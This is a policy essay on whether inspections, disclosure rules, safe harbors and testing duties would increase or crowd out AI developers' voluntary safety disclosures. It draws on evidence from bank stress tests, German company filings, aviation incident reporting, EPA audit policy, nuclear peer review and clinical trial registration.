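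For AI, this means that document demands, unlike independent tests, would crowd out voluntary disclosure. If reading the files uncovers half of the hidden results that the inspector's own tests would have missed, the threshold is 0.387 whether those tests find nothing or 90% of what there is to know. An inspector with both powers will rarely cause crowding in, because when a developer holds a result, the inspector can find it in the files as well as through tests.

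Inspection could still lead developers to volunteer more evidence if the regulator kept their files confidential, and ran and published its own tests only where a developer had none. The public would then know which developers had no results, so silence from the others would suggest they were hiding bad ones, and more developers would volunteer their results. This would work only if outsiders understood the arrangement. Developers might also stop testing and wait for the regulator to do it.

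The type of information matters too. Frenkel and colleagues expect crowding out for internal accounts, clinical trials and oil drilling, since an analyst is very unlikely to learn those results before the manager does. For news about market conditions or competitors, they think either effect is plausible. A developer's internal test logs are like clinical trial results. Misuse of a model after release is more like market news, because a security researcher or the police may hear about it before the developer does.

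Crowding out can occur even if the inspector never sees the developer's files, because sometimes there is nothing for anyone to find. Suppose 15 of the 25 developers without results had nothing to find and the other 10 missed something. An inspector that independently finds half of what there is to find exposes half of the 75 informed developers but only 5 of the 25 uninformed ones. When the inspector finds nothing, outsiders therefore conclude that the developer probably found nothing either, and the threshold rises to 0.371.

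This case seems relevant to hazards that nobody yet knows how to measure. Banerjee and colleagues' model suggested that official information would draw out more evidence about unfamiliar hazards, because outsiders doubt that developers have any. Here, though, that same doubt lets a silent developer claim it has no evidence, and an inspection that finds nothing makes the claim more believable. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the inspector has better methods than the developer, since an inspector with better methods will sometimes find what the developer missed.

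### The embarrassment of exposure

In the model so far, a developer loses nothing extra when the inspector publishes a result the developer had hidden. In practice, the developer may be sued or lose customers' trust. Frenkel and colleagues extend the model to include such a loss, which grows as outsiders become more confident that the firm knew the result all along.

If the inspector finds only results that developers already hold, exposure proves concealment, and a penalty for concealment can reverse the first row of the table. Suppose an exposed developer loses 0.2 on top of being valued at its true quality. The threshold then falls from 0.387 to 0.206, below the 0.333 that applied with no inspector. A loss of 0.056 would be enough to cancel the crowding out. An inspection power that appears to discourage disclosure may therefore encourage it if exposure is even mildly embarrassing.

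If an inspector also finds things developers didn't know, an exposed developer can plausibly claim ignorance. Suppose the inspector finds half of what developers know and half of what they don't, and an exposed developer loses 0.2 times the probability, as outsiders judge it, that it knew. The threshold is then 0.253. Raising the multiplier from 0.2 to 2 lowers the threshold to 0.070, which is still above zero. As fewer developers hide results, outsiders become readier to believe that an exposed developer didn't know, so the penalty for exposure shrinks. This is why Frenkel and colleagues find that no such penalty, however large, brings full disclosure.

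An inspector can also choose whether to disclose that a developer already knew of a weakness, which could embarrass the developer. The report can describe the weakness and leave outsiders to guess whether the developer knew, or it can add that the developer's own test found the same weakness six months earlier.

### When official information replaces the firm's own

The closest real-world test of the model comes from stock analysts. When brokerage firms merge or close, some companies lose an analyst for reasons unrelated to their own affairs. Frenkel and colleagues cite two studies in which these companies responded by giving investors more forecasts of their own profits. The extra forecasts restored only part of the lost liquidity (the ease of trading a company's shares). This matches both of the model's predictions, that companies disclose less when more analysts cover them and that public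 information still improves overall.

The studies' inference that analysts mostly uncover what managers already know is weaker than the finding it rests on, because nobody observed what the managers knew. Companies would also give more guidance after losing an analyst if investors simply asked them for it.

Compulsory filings seem to have a similar effect. American listed companies must file a Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, when certain events occur. In August 2004 the SEC added eight new items to the form and shortened most filing deadlines to four business days, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts New Rules Requiring Public Companies to Report Additional Matters*. *Voluntary and mandatory disclosures* (Noh, So and Weber, 2019) finds that more 8-K filings are associated with less voluntary guidance from companies, and that this relationship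 became stronger after the 2004 expansion.

The main weakness is that companies don't have eventful periods at random. A company going through a merger or a change of leadership must file more often and may also find its profits harder to forecast. The relationship strengthened after 2004, which suggests this isn't the whole explanation. But every listed company faced the new rule at the same time, so other changes in those years could have contributed.

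Noh and colleagues also find signs that companies began using the form differently. Before 2004, companies tended to file more when their profits fell. That link weakened afterwards, which suggests that companies had begun to put more general news into their filings and so had less need for guidance. Some of the lost guidance had therefore moved into the filings. If AI developers had to file frequent safety reports, they might likewise put general safety news in those reports and shorten their system cards. A count of system-card pages would then exaggerate how much information had been lost.

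The substitution also works in reverse. The SEC lets companies redact parts of some compulsory filings if the details would help competitors. *Disclosure Substitution*, by Heinle, Samuels and Taylor, models a manager who can withhold details from a compulsory report and volunteer a summary, such as an earnings forecast. Each kind of disclosure has its own cost, so a manager who finds the details too sensitive to disclose may still be willing to publish the summary. In a comprehensive sample of filings that allowed redaction, companies that redacted were indeed more likely to make voluntary disclosures.

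This is again a correlation, because companies choose when to redact. A company with a valuable new contract has both details to protect and good news to announce. But if the result does reflect substitution, it suggests that developers allowed to black out sensitive parts of a compulsory safety report would volunteer something in their place. They might withhold the prompts that broke a safeguard and publish an overall judgment that the safeguard is adequate. Readers would then have a claim they can't check instead of evidence, even though the number of voluntary disclosures would rise.

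### When one compelled report leads to more

European bank stress tests produced the opposite result. During the eurozone debt crisis, investors worried about how much government debt each bank held, especially debt issued by Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain. Few banks gave details. In July 2010, supervisors published the results of a stress test and urged the participating banks to publish their holdings by country, which most did. In July 2011, the European Banking Authority itself published a detailed breakdown for each bank, and in December it added holdings through credit derivatives. It didn't commit to publishing any of this again.

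The banks knew their own holdings, so this is a case of an official body repeating what firms already know. Bischof and Daske (2012), in *Mandatory supervisory disclosure, voluntary disclosure, and risk-taking of financial institutions*, found that the banks disclosed more afterwards, not less as the simple version of the argument implies. They read 2,012 financial reports and presentations from late 2009 to the end of 2011, covering 82 banks that took part in the tests, 104 other banks and 87 insurers. They measured how many institutions began to report each item immediately after supervisors revealed it. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of institutions reporting each item.

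| Item, and when supervisors first revealed it | Tested banks | Other institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Government debt by country (July 2010) | +16.2 | +1.5 |
| How the bank accounts for that debt (July 2011) | +48.5 | +12.0 |
| When the debt falls due (July 2011) | +34.4 | +10.5 |
| Other lending by country (July 2011) | +14.1 | −0.4 |

The timing makes a coincidence less likely. If the crisis alone had made investors demand more information, they would have had no obvious reason to want accounting details just after July 2011 and derivatives just after December. The gap between tested banks and the others also shrank in the next reporting period, from 36.5 points to 6.8 for accounting details, so most of the response came in the first report after the official release.

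Bischof and Daske attribute the result to the cost of first-time disclosure. A bank has to build a system to gather the figures, and it gives away information that rivals or lenders may use. The stress test forced banks to bear those costs once, which made further disclosure cheaper. The model by Frenkel and colleagues can't produce this effect because it has neither a cost of disclosure nor a second period.

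Another explanation fits the disclosure game better. Once supervisors had published a bank's holdings, everyone knew that the bank had the figures and could produce them in a standard format. A bank that left them out of its next report could hardly claim not to have them. An inspection can therefore make withholding evidence safer at first, because it clears the developers it didn't expose, but riskier the following year, because it establishes what developers are able to measure. Banks with good news, meaning holdings that were below average or had shrunk, also generally started reporting sooner, as the disclosure models predict.

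The study has several weaknesses. Supervisors didn't choose the tested banks at random, and these banks differed from the others in size and other ways. For the 2010 test, one of the main statistical results disappears once Bischof and Daske control for such differences. National regulators may also have put pressure on banks in private. In Italy, ten firms started reporting immediately after the market regulator publicly asked for more disclosure, although excluding them doesn't change the main results. Finally, 37.9% of the European firms in the sample still reported nothing about their government debt in their 2011 accounts.

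Investors appear to have noticed which banks kept disclosing. Bischof and Daske (2013), in *Mandatory Disclosure, Voluntary Disclosure, and Stock Market Liquidity*, report that shares in the tested banks generally became harder to trade after the 2011 test. They attribute this entirely to the banks that didn't commit to continued disclosure. The earlier paper also found that the banks with the worst simulated results cut their holdings of risky government debt the most. Supervisors were pressing weak banks in other ways at the same time, so publication may not have caused those cuts.

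A one-off official release of AI test results could have a similar effect, but only if the next round of tests is comparable. A bank's holdings of Greek debt mean much the same thing from one quarter to the next, but a developer's next model may be so much better that the old test is useless, or the developer may have replaced the test with one that nobody else uses. The developer could then truthfully say that it has no comparable figure. The stress-test pattern is more likely where regulators keep the same format through several generations of models.

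### Firms that the rule leaves out

Disclosure rules often apply to only some firms in an industry. If banks and customers can learn about the industry from those firms' reports, the other firms have less need to explain themselves and may volunteer less information. *When you talk, I remain silent* (Breuer, Hombach and Müller, 2021) tests for this effect among private companies in Germany.

German law had required companies with limited liability to publish their accounts since the 1980s, but courts didn't pursue offenders and only 5–10% complied. In 2007 the government centralized enforcement and introduced escalating fines. Compliance rose above 90%, and the accounts of more than 900,000 companies became public for the first time. Businesses whose owners have unlimited liability didn't have to publish anything before or after the reform.

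Breuer and colleagues used confidential records for 2000–2011 from Creditreform, Germany's largest corporate credit bureau, which covers several million firms. After the reform, the share of limited-liability companies with accounts in the bureau's database rose by 28 percentage points, a 68% increase. The share fell by nearly 14 points, or 43%, among businesses that the law didn't cover. The two groups had followed similar paths before the reform, and the fall began only after the newly compulsory accounts had appeared.

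The uncovered businesses made up 56% of the database. Weighting each change by the size of its group gives a gain of roughly 12 points from the companies that had to publish and a loss of roughly 8 points from the businesses that didn't. The loss cancelled about three-fifths of the gain in this database, but this calculation leaves out the public register, which gained a great deal.

The figures describe what one credit bureau collected, and the businesses the rule didn't cover may have been as willing to talk as before. The bureau had less reason to ask them because so many accounts were available for free. It also estimates a firm's missing figures from those of other firms in the same industry. But if the people who used to ask for information stop asking, the effect on what they know is much the same as if businesses had stopped answering.

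A second comparison is closer to firms' own decisions. Under the same law, medium-sized companies had to publish audited accounts with an income statement and a management report, while small ones had to publish only a condensed balance sheet with brief notes. A company counted as medium-sized if it exceeded two of three limits for two consecutive years: assets of €4.84 million, sales of €9.68 million and 50 employees. Companies just above and just below the threshold were otherwise similar.

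Breuer and colleagues estimated what each company would have published without the rules from the filings of much larger companies, which probably publish more than the law requires. They divided the length of each filing by the number of clicks it received, their measure of interest in the company. Medium-sized companies near the size cutoff published 65% more than this benchmark implied, while small companies just below it published 35% less. In an earlier draft of *When you talk, I remain silent*, Breuer, Hombach and Müller (2019) put the differences at about 2.8 extra pages for medium-sized companies and 1.2 fewer pages for small ones.

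The benchmark is the weak point, because it assumes that companies would publish in proportion to the interest in them. Some other results don't depend on this assumption. The gap between small and medium companies was wider in industries where firms' fortunes moved together and where more of a company's local competitors had to publish, as one would expect if outsiders were learning about small companies from their competitors. The earlier draft also reports no such effect at two other size limits where the rules barely changed.

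Together, the estimates imply that when regulated companies publish 10% more, similar unregulated ones publish about 5% less. The small companies had a minimal duty of their own, but they still cut back on what they had been publishing beyond it.

### What this means for laws aimed at the largest developers

AI laws also tend to single out the biggest developers. Among providers of general-purpose models, the EU AI Act requires only those with the most capable models to report serious incidents, and SB 1047 would have covered only developers of very large models. This makes sense because the largest models are the most likely to have new dangerous capabilities, and paperwork burdens small companies most. But the German evidence suggests a drawback that would not show up in a study of only the covered developers.

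Suppose that 5 large developers each publish 100 pages of safety evidence a year and 20 smaller ones each publish 20 pages. A new law makes the large developers publish 60% more, which adds 300 pages. If the smaller developers responded at the German rate, they would publish 30% less, which removes 120. Outsiders still gain 180 pages, but they know less about the smaller developers than before. (Nobody has estimated the rate for AI, so the example shows only how the sums work.)

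The size of the response should depend on how much one developer's evidence reveals about another's model. A small company that adapts a large developer's openly released model can cite the original safety report, much of which may still apply, and customers will probably accept it. But if the company's additional training has weakened the safeguards, the report will be wrong about what customers most need to know. Large developers' reports are more informative about hazards that all models at a certain level of capability share, such as the ability to find flaws in software, than about how carefully a particular company controls access to its model.

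Smaller developers might also respond by publishing more. Breuer and colleagues note a rival theory that companies outside the rule publish more to compete for attention with those inside it. They found no sign of this among German private companies, most of which were presumably not trying to attract international investors. But a small AI company hoping to sell to a bank may well copy the format of the compulsory reports, since the bank's staff will have learned to expect it. If that is right, smaller developers selling to large corporate customers would publish more, and those selling directly to the public would publish less.

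A developer just below the legal threshold would matter most, because its model may be nearly as capable as those the law covers. Similarly, the German companies that cut back were among the largest that the law still classed as small, so they had more reason to publish than a typical small firm and more voluntary disclosure to cut.

### From lenders and investors to people who need safety evidence

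Most of this evidence comes from companies reporting facts they already knew. The stress tests, the SEC filings and the German accounts all concern a firm's own finances, yet disclosure rose in the first case and fell in the other two, so whether an inspector repeats what the firm knows can't be the whole explanation. It also seems to matter whether the official release covers the firm itself, creates a lasting expectation, or gives outsiders a substitute for evidence from firms that the rule doesn't cover. None of the studies isolates the effect of an inspector that discovers things firms didn't know, as an AI institute with better tests than the developers' own would. They therefore don't test the theory's prediction that such an inspector leads firms to disclose more.

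The German companies may be a better guide to AI than the listed ones. The German companies' main audiences were lenders, suppliers and customers, who use accounts to decide whether to do business with a company. A hospital choosing an AI model is in roughly that position, and like those lenders, it might settle for what it knows about similar models from other developers. Listed companies' earnings forecasts, by contrast, serve investors who will learn the real profit within months.

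Lenders also bear the loss if they misjudge a company, so they have a reason to seek the information themselves when nobody supplies it. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who never bought it, and a developer doesn't lose sales to them by withholding the evidence they need. The finance studies are therefore most informative about evidence that customers want for their own purposes, such as how often a model leaks private data or gives wrong medical advice, and least informative about evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Official information has little voluntary evidence about weapons to crowd out, unless developers publish it for reasons other than sales, such as their staff's concern or the hope of influencing the law.

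## Second dividing point: whether volunteered bad news is punished

A regulator that can inspect a company can usually penalize it too, so anyone who reports bad news to it is supplying evidence against themselves. In Kaplow and Shavell's calculation, a rule-breaker confesses when the penalty for confessing is no higher than the expected penalty for silence. This assumes that people can estimate both, but in practice a pilot or a company has to guess who will read a report, whether a prosecutor or a journalist can obtain it, and whether the authority will keep its promises. Aviation authorities have changed the terms they offer to people who report several times over fifty years, sometimes with large effects on reporting. Environmental and nuclear bodies have offered similar terms to companies, which resemble AI developers more closely than pilots do.

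### How American pilots report mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* notes that United Airlines had a similar incident that October but shared it only within the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces American aviation rules, started a reporting program in 1975 and got little response. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) reports that most aviation organizations opposed the program because they distrusted the FAA. In an earlier program for reporting near misses, the agency had promised immunity, withdrawn the promise after about a year, and eventually abandoned the program for lack of reports.

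In 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting safety reports to NASA, which does aviation research but can't punish pilots. Reports rose about tenfold, according to congressional testimony by supporters of the system. The FAA had already offered to waive penalties under its own program, so the change of recipient probably mattered a great deal. But pilots' and controllers' organizations had also agreed to recommend the new system to their members, after persuading the FAA to keep airline names and aircraft models out of the database.

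The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA an account of what went wrong, with their contact details on a detachable strip. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may call the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip as proof of filing, removes anything else that could identify the reporter, and destroys the original. If a report describes a hazard, such as a confusing chart or a defective navigation aid, NASA alerts whoever has the authority to fix it.

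The FAA may not use a report against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of the same violation in another way, it may record the violation, but it doesn't fine the reporter or suspend their license. To qualify for this waiver, the reporter must have broken the rule inadvertently, filed within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it, and had no other violation on record for five years. Crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence don't qualify. Without the waiver, a pilot whose mistake a controller had already seen would have much less reason to file.

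Airlines and repair stations can also run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which the regulator reads employees' reports. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a committee reviews each report. Its members are a company manager, an FAA inspector and, where there is one, a representative of the employees or their union. The committee tries to agree on whether to accept the report and what to do about it. If the members can't agree on whether to accept a report of an apparent violation, the FAA member decides.

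The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts, and the employer can't base discipline on it. In return, the employee must complete any corrective action, such as retraining. The committee rejects reports of reckless or intentional violations, and of anything involving crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. If a report involves any of those last four, the FAA may use the whole report as evidence. If the committee rejects a report only because the conduct was reckless, the FAA may use only the basic facts, such as the flight number and the apparent violation, to start its own investigation.

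These protections cover employees. If a report shows that the airline itself broke a rule, the FAA may deal with that under a separate program for voluntary disclosures by companies. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) describes the version for aircraft manufacturers. The FAA's general policy is to forgo enforcement against a company that detects a violation, discloses it and promptly corrects it. It can accept a company's disclosure even if it has already learned of the violation from an employee's report, so such a report doesn't by itself disqualify the company from this protection.

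### Denmark makes reporting compulsory and safe

Denmark changed its reporting terms twice, with opposite results. In 1997, the country's freedom of information act required the Danish aviation authority to release the contents of incident reports. Airlines protested, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen (2007) in *Learning from Incidents*. Christensen, who worked for the authority, presents this episode as the origin of the later reform.

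In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why his members were reluctant to report. Parliament then unanimously passed a law, effective August 2001, that made reporting compulsory, prohibited the authority from disclosing reports, and barred prosecution based on their contents. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) adds that immunity depends on reporting within 72 hours and doesn't cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by substance abuse.

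Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, gives the authority's own figures. Reports of flight incidents, which pilots had previously filed under a voluntary system, rose by more than 75%. In 2002 the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds. About 2,500 concerned flight operations and about 870 concerned air traffic control, including many of a kind that nobody had reported before. According to the Global Aviation Information Network, controllers at Naviair, the Danish air traffic company, filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after.

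This 65-fold rise mostly reflects a greater willingness to report, since Danish airspace can't have become that much more dangerous in a year. Reports of aircraft flying closer together than the rules allow rose far less, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Radar records these events, so controllers had less chance of concealing them.

Some of the increase in pilots' reports was probably a recovery from the 1997 disclosures. If these reports had also fallen by half and stayed there until 2001, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only about 88% of their 1996 level.

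The figures also don't show how much the duty, the secrecy and the immunity each contributed, because all three were introduced together. Naviair's new investigation department, briefings for controllers and electronic reporting may have contributed too. Of the legal changes, the duty to report probably had the least effect on its own. An authority can't punish a pilot for failing to report an incident it never hears about, so reporting many incidents is voluntary in practice even when the law requires it.

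Other countries' experience suggests that fear of the courts discourages reporting. The aviation journalist Moxon describes an example from the Netherlands, where a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its takeoff in 1998 because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a case against three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but imposed no punishment. Controllers' reports then fell by 50%, apparently because the prosecution alone was enough to deter them.

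Britain and New Zealand also combine a duty to report with some protection. The British regulator promises not to prosecute inadvertent breaches that it learns of only through a report, unless they amount to gross negligence. Paylor (2007) calls non-punitive reporting a cornerstone of safety management in British air traffic control. New Zealand law also protects reports, but makes an exception for anyone who caused "unnecessary danger". The Global Aviation Information Network records the New Zealand regulator's view that the country's aviation law punishes carelessness and unnecessary danger, which effectively outlaws ordinary human error and makes people hesitate to report. The law would protect far more mistakes if it made an exception only for recklessness. In the same publication, the psychologist James Reason says that aviation organizations judge as culpable only about 10% of the actions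 that contribute to bad events.

### What a count of reports can show

Reports can rise while danger falls. Suppose controllers have 1,000 incidents one year and report 10% of them, then have 500 the next year and report 60%. Reports triple, from 100 to 300, while incidents halve. Someone who knew only the number of reports would conclude that safety had got much worse.

A falling count is also hard to interpret. Danish private pilots were involved in 23 reported runway incursions (an aircraft on a runway without permission or in someone's way) in 2002. The number rose to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. The authority had run a safety campaign in late 2002, and Christensen describes the figures as a gradual improvement. The campaign may have made pilots more willing to report at first and more careful later. Pilots may also have lost interest in reporting, but a general loss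 of interest is less likely because total reports averaged about 3,700 a year over the period. A count of flights at the airport where most of these incursions happened would help show why the number fell.

Safety and reporting can also change independently. An independent study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, found that air traffic safety had improved in all respects except the rate of incident reporting, according to FlightGlobal. Eurocontrol attributed the poor reporting to the lack of legal protection in most European countries.

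The article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the American reports as statistically valid data, because people choose whether to file. The reports are mainly useful for revealing particular hazards. Analysis of the Danish reports, for example, traced most of the runway incursions to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Regulators could likewise use AI incident reports to learn how safeguards fail, without claiming that a developer with more reports has a worse model.

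### The Audit Policy and companies that confess

Under its 1995 Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces fines for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and fix them. The current version normally gives a company 21 days to disclose a violation and 60 days to correct it. The EPA then waives the punitive part of the fine, but it can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. If the company found the violation by chance rather than through a systematic audit or compliance program, the EPA cuts the punitive part by 75%.

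The EPA also agrees not to recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the conditions, and not to routinely request audit reports. The policy doesn't cover repeated violations, violations that cause serious harm, or those a company finds through monitoring the law already requires. To qualify, a company must also disclose a violation before an inspector discovers it.

Many states have gone further by passing audit-privilege laws, starting with Oregon in 1993. An audit privilege lets a company keep its internal audit report out of court. Some states also grant immunity from penalties for violations that a company discloses. The EPA objected to the broader laws because they could hide evidence that enforcers need. Privilege makes it safer for a company to look for problems, which partly addresses the concern that compulsory reporting discourages testing. But a company can benefit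 from privilege without telling anyone what it found, while it gets immunity only if it discloses the violation.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel assembled a national dataset to compare facilities that disclosed violations under the federal policy with facilities that didn't. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if the law gave them immunity for the violations they disclosed. Both results fit Kaplow and Shavell's calculation. The link with inspections may overstate their effect, because regulators don't inspect at random, and a facility with obvious problems may both attract inspectors and have more to disclose.

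Sarah Stafford found a similar pattern for hazardous waste in *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007). Facilities that regulators inspected often were more likely to disclose violations, and those that disclosed were less likely to be inspected afterwards. She suggests that some facilities may disclose in order to reduce later scrutiny. If so, a regulator that inspects less after every disclosure could end up paying the least attention to companies that disclose for that reason.

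*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) examined whether disclosers deserved the lighter scrutiny. It also found that regulators shifted enforcement away from disclosers, and that these facilities then improved their compliance and environmental performance. On that evidence, the regulators' trust was justified on average. Disclosing may not have caused the improvement, because a company that has decided to take compliance seriously may both disclose its past violations and prevent new ones.

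In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel followed industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely if they had poor compliance records or had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. Frequent inspection therefore seems to support candor better than a threat aimed at one company. Inspecting every large AI developer on a regular schedule would be closer to the first approach, while seeking a voluntary commitment from a developer in trouble would be closer to the second.

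### Confidential evaluations in nuclear power

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute sends teams of experts, including staff from other plants, to evaluate each plant about every two years. It gives the results to the operator but doesn't publish them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, separately stations its own inspectors at the plants, requires operators to report specified events, publishes most of its findings and can shut a plant down.

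The institute can't fine anyone, so it relies on other pressures. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how the institute compares plants in front of the industry's chief executives, who don't want to be seen running the worst one. Its ratings also affect insurance costs. Executives also believed that another serious accident anywhere would threaten every nuclear company. If an operator ignores its peers, the regulator can act.

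Rees also shows how slowly private criticism can work. The institute had criticized management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before 1987, when the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president later added to the pressure on the company's leaders, several of whom left. The institute's evaluations and influence had not been enough to fix the weaknesses it evidently knew about, and people living nearby knew nothing about its warnings.

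Confidentiality has also survived a challenge in court. The institute gave the Commission its analyses of plant events on condition that it didn't release them, and a campaign group sued to obtain them. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission could withhold them. It reasoned that the government would lose access to voluntary information if companies feared its release, and it protected voluntary submissions more strongly than compulsory ones. A 2019 Supreme Court decision made that difference less important by extending the protection of confidential business information generally. But where the law protects only what companies volunteer, requiring them to submit the same documents can make those documents easier for the public to obtain, and companies may then write them less candidly.

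### What protection costs

Protecting people who report can let offenders escape penalties. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, made this complaint about NASA's reporting system in 1979. At the time, one report protected everyone involved in an incident from penalties. Bond told Congress that his agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116, about a quarter of the combined total. He also said at least one airline had given pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

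John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee overseeing the FAA, disputed how much of the damage immunity caused. According to Eisenbraun, Burton found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't check with NASA within the 45 days allowed, and that another 40% involved faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. The system's managers examined about 3,300 FAA queries from 1978 and found a matching report for 175, or about 5%.

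Bond and his critics could both have been right about the numbers. Perhaps most pilots involved in an incident don't file a report, but those who expect punishment do, to protect themselves. Immunity would then affect few incidents overall but a large share of the cases the FAA most wanted to pursue.

The two sides compromised later in 1979. Immunity now covered only the person who filed, and only if the FAA had found no earlier violation by that person since the program began. The FAA later shortened this period to five years. It could also complete its investigation and record a violation. Reports to NASA nevertheless grew from about 5,000 a year to 106,087 in 2023, though online filing and reports submitted through company programs probably account for part of that growth.

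Safe harbors for companies can fail more seriously. In 2007 Southwest Airlines used the FAA's disclosure program to report that it had missed required fuselage inspections on 46 aircraft. The program requires a company to stop a violation when it discloses it, but Southwest kept flying some of those aircraft for several days. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure anyway. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2008 the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million. The program protected Southwest because the official running it was too close to the airline, and the public learned about it only because other officials objected.

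Protection may also attract reports of little value. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations that companies disclosed under the Audit Policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than pollution. Companies may have been confessing to small violations while hiding large ones. But an internal audit can also find a missing form more easily than an unmeasured leak, and the policy itself excludes the most harmful violations.

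Reading large numbers of minor reports also takes staff time. By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 aviation reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, or one alert for every 278 reports. Reports that didn't lead to an alert may still have been useful, since several routine accounts of the same mistake can reveal a pattern. But an AI regulator with a small staff would have trouble keeping up if developers protected themselves by reporting every failed safeguard. It could require brief reports of minor failures and full ones only where it saw a pattern.

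### Which features recur, and what changes with AI

The systems that use compulsion and still get candid reports limit what officials can do with a report, but officials can still find violations in other ways. The FAA can investigate on independent evidence, the EPA inspects factories, and nuclear inspectors work at the plants. The protections also exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, and the American programs for companies require the company to fix the problem. In the United States, where pilots distrusted the FAA, it helped to send reports to a body that can't punish anyone. This doesn't seem essential, because Denmark's regulator receives reports itself under a law that restricts their use.

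Almost all of these reporting schemes offer confidentiality, which would be harder to provide for AI. NASA can conceal a pilot's identity among many thousands, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an account of a failure in a widely used coding assistant may identify its developer even without a name. The regulator could combine several companies' reports before publishing, but it might then have to wait months for a second similar case. Protection for AI developers would therefore have to depend mainly on legal limits on who sees a report and how they may use it.

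Commercial secrecy adds a difficulty that the nuclear institute largely avoided. When the institute was founded, most American electric utilities had regional monopolies, so a utility risked losing few customers by sending an expert to another company's plant. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. A detailed report on how a safeguard failed may reveal how a model works, so a committee of rival developers would be poorly suited to review it. Government staff or independent evaluators could review it under strict confidentiality rules if they had enough expertise.

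The aviation evidence also concerns individuals reporting their own mistakes, whereas AI incident laws generally place the duty to report on companies, so information has to pass from engineers to managers and then to the regulator. A safe harbor for the company does little to protect an engineer who fears dismissal, and the company may still fear losing customers even if its engineers are protected. American aviation offers separate protection at each stage, which makes it a better model for AI than a system that protects only one stage.

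Confidentiality may matter more to a developer than immunity, since a fine may be only a small part of what it fears. Even if the regulator waives the fine, the developer may still face lawsuits, bad publicity or a stricter law. The fall in Danish reports after 1997 suggests that publicity alone can discourage reporting, although one episode in a small country can't show how large the effect would be for AI companies.

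Safe harbors are therefore likely to increase what regulators learn more than what the public learns. Denmark narrows that gap by publishing anonymous summaries of its reports, and NASA by maintaining a public database with the identifying details removed. There are so few AI developers that anonymity might not hide which one reported, so an AI regulator could instead publish a report only after the developer had fixed the weakness, as software companies commonly do with security flaws. That would protect users while the weakness was open to attack and give outsiders the technical details later. Some weaknesses have no known fix, so the regulator would also need a deadline for publishing at least a general warning.

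## Third dividing point: whether a duty to report comes with a duty to test

A safe harbor helps a regulator learn about a problem only if somebody has found it. In the model by Dahm and colleagues, a duty to report gives a firm a reason not to test, because a firm that skips a test has nothing to report. A law can prevent this by also requiring the test, usually by barring a firm from selling a product until it has supplied the results.

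Drug and chemical laws combine the duties to test and to report in different ways. An American drug company must run clinical trials before it can sell a new drug, and a separate law requires it to publish many of the results. For forty years, American chemical law required companies to report known dangers but required very little testing. European chemical law now requires companies to provide data on a chemical before they can sell it.

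### Trials on the public record

The American rules followed several scandals over hidden results. SmithKline Beecham, for example, concealed evidence that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts, according to The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*. In 2005, before Congress acted, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered at the outset. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) reports that new registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public database, rose from about 30 a week to 220.

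The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsors of certain drug and medical device trials, usually companies or universities, to register the trials and report their results. The law covers a little less than a quarter of all clinical trials, according to a 2021 estimate cited by The Good Men Project. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) sets out the current deadlines. Sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and submit results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, even if they stopped the trial early. Those still seeking approval can delay results for up to two more years. The law exempts Phase 1 trials, the small early studies that mainly check safety and dosage. Until a regulation known as the Final Rule ended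 the exemption in 2017, sponsors also didn't have to report results for drugs that never won approval, so many failures stayed out of the database.

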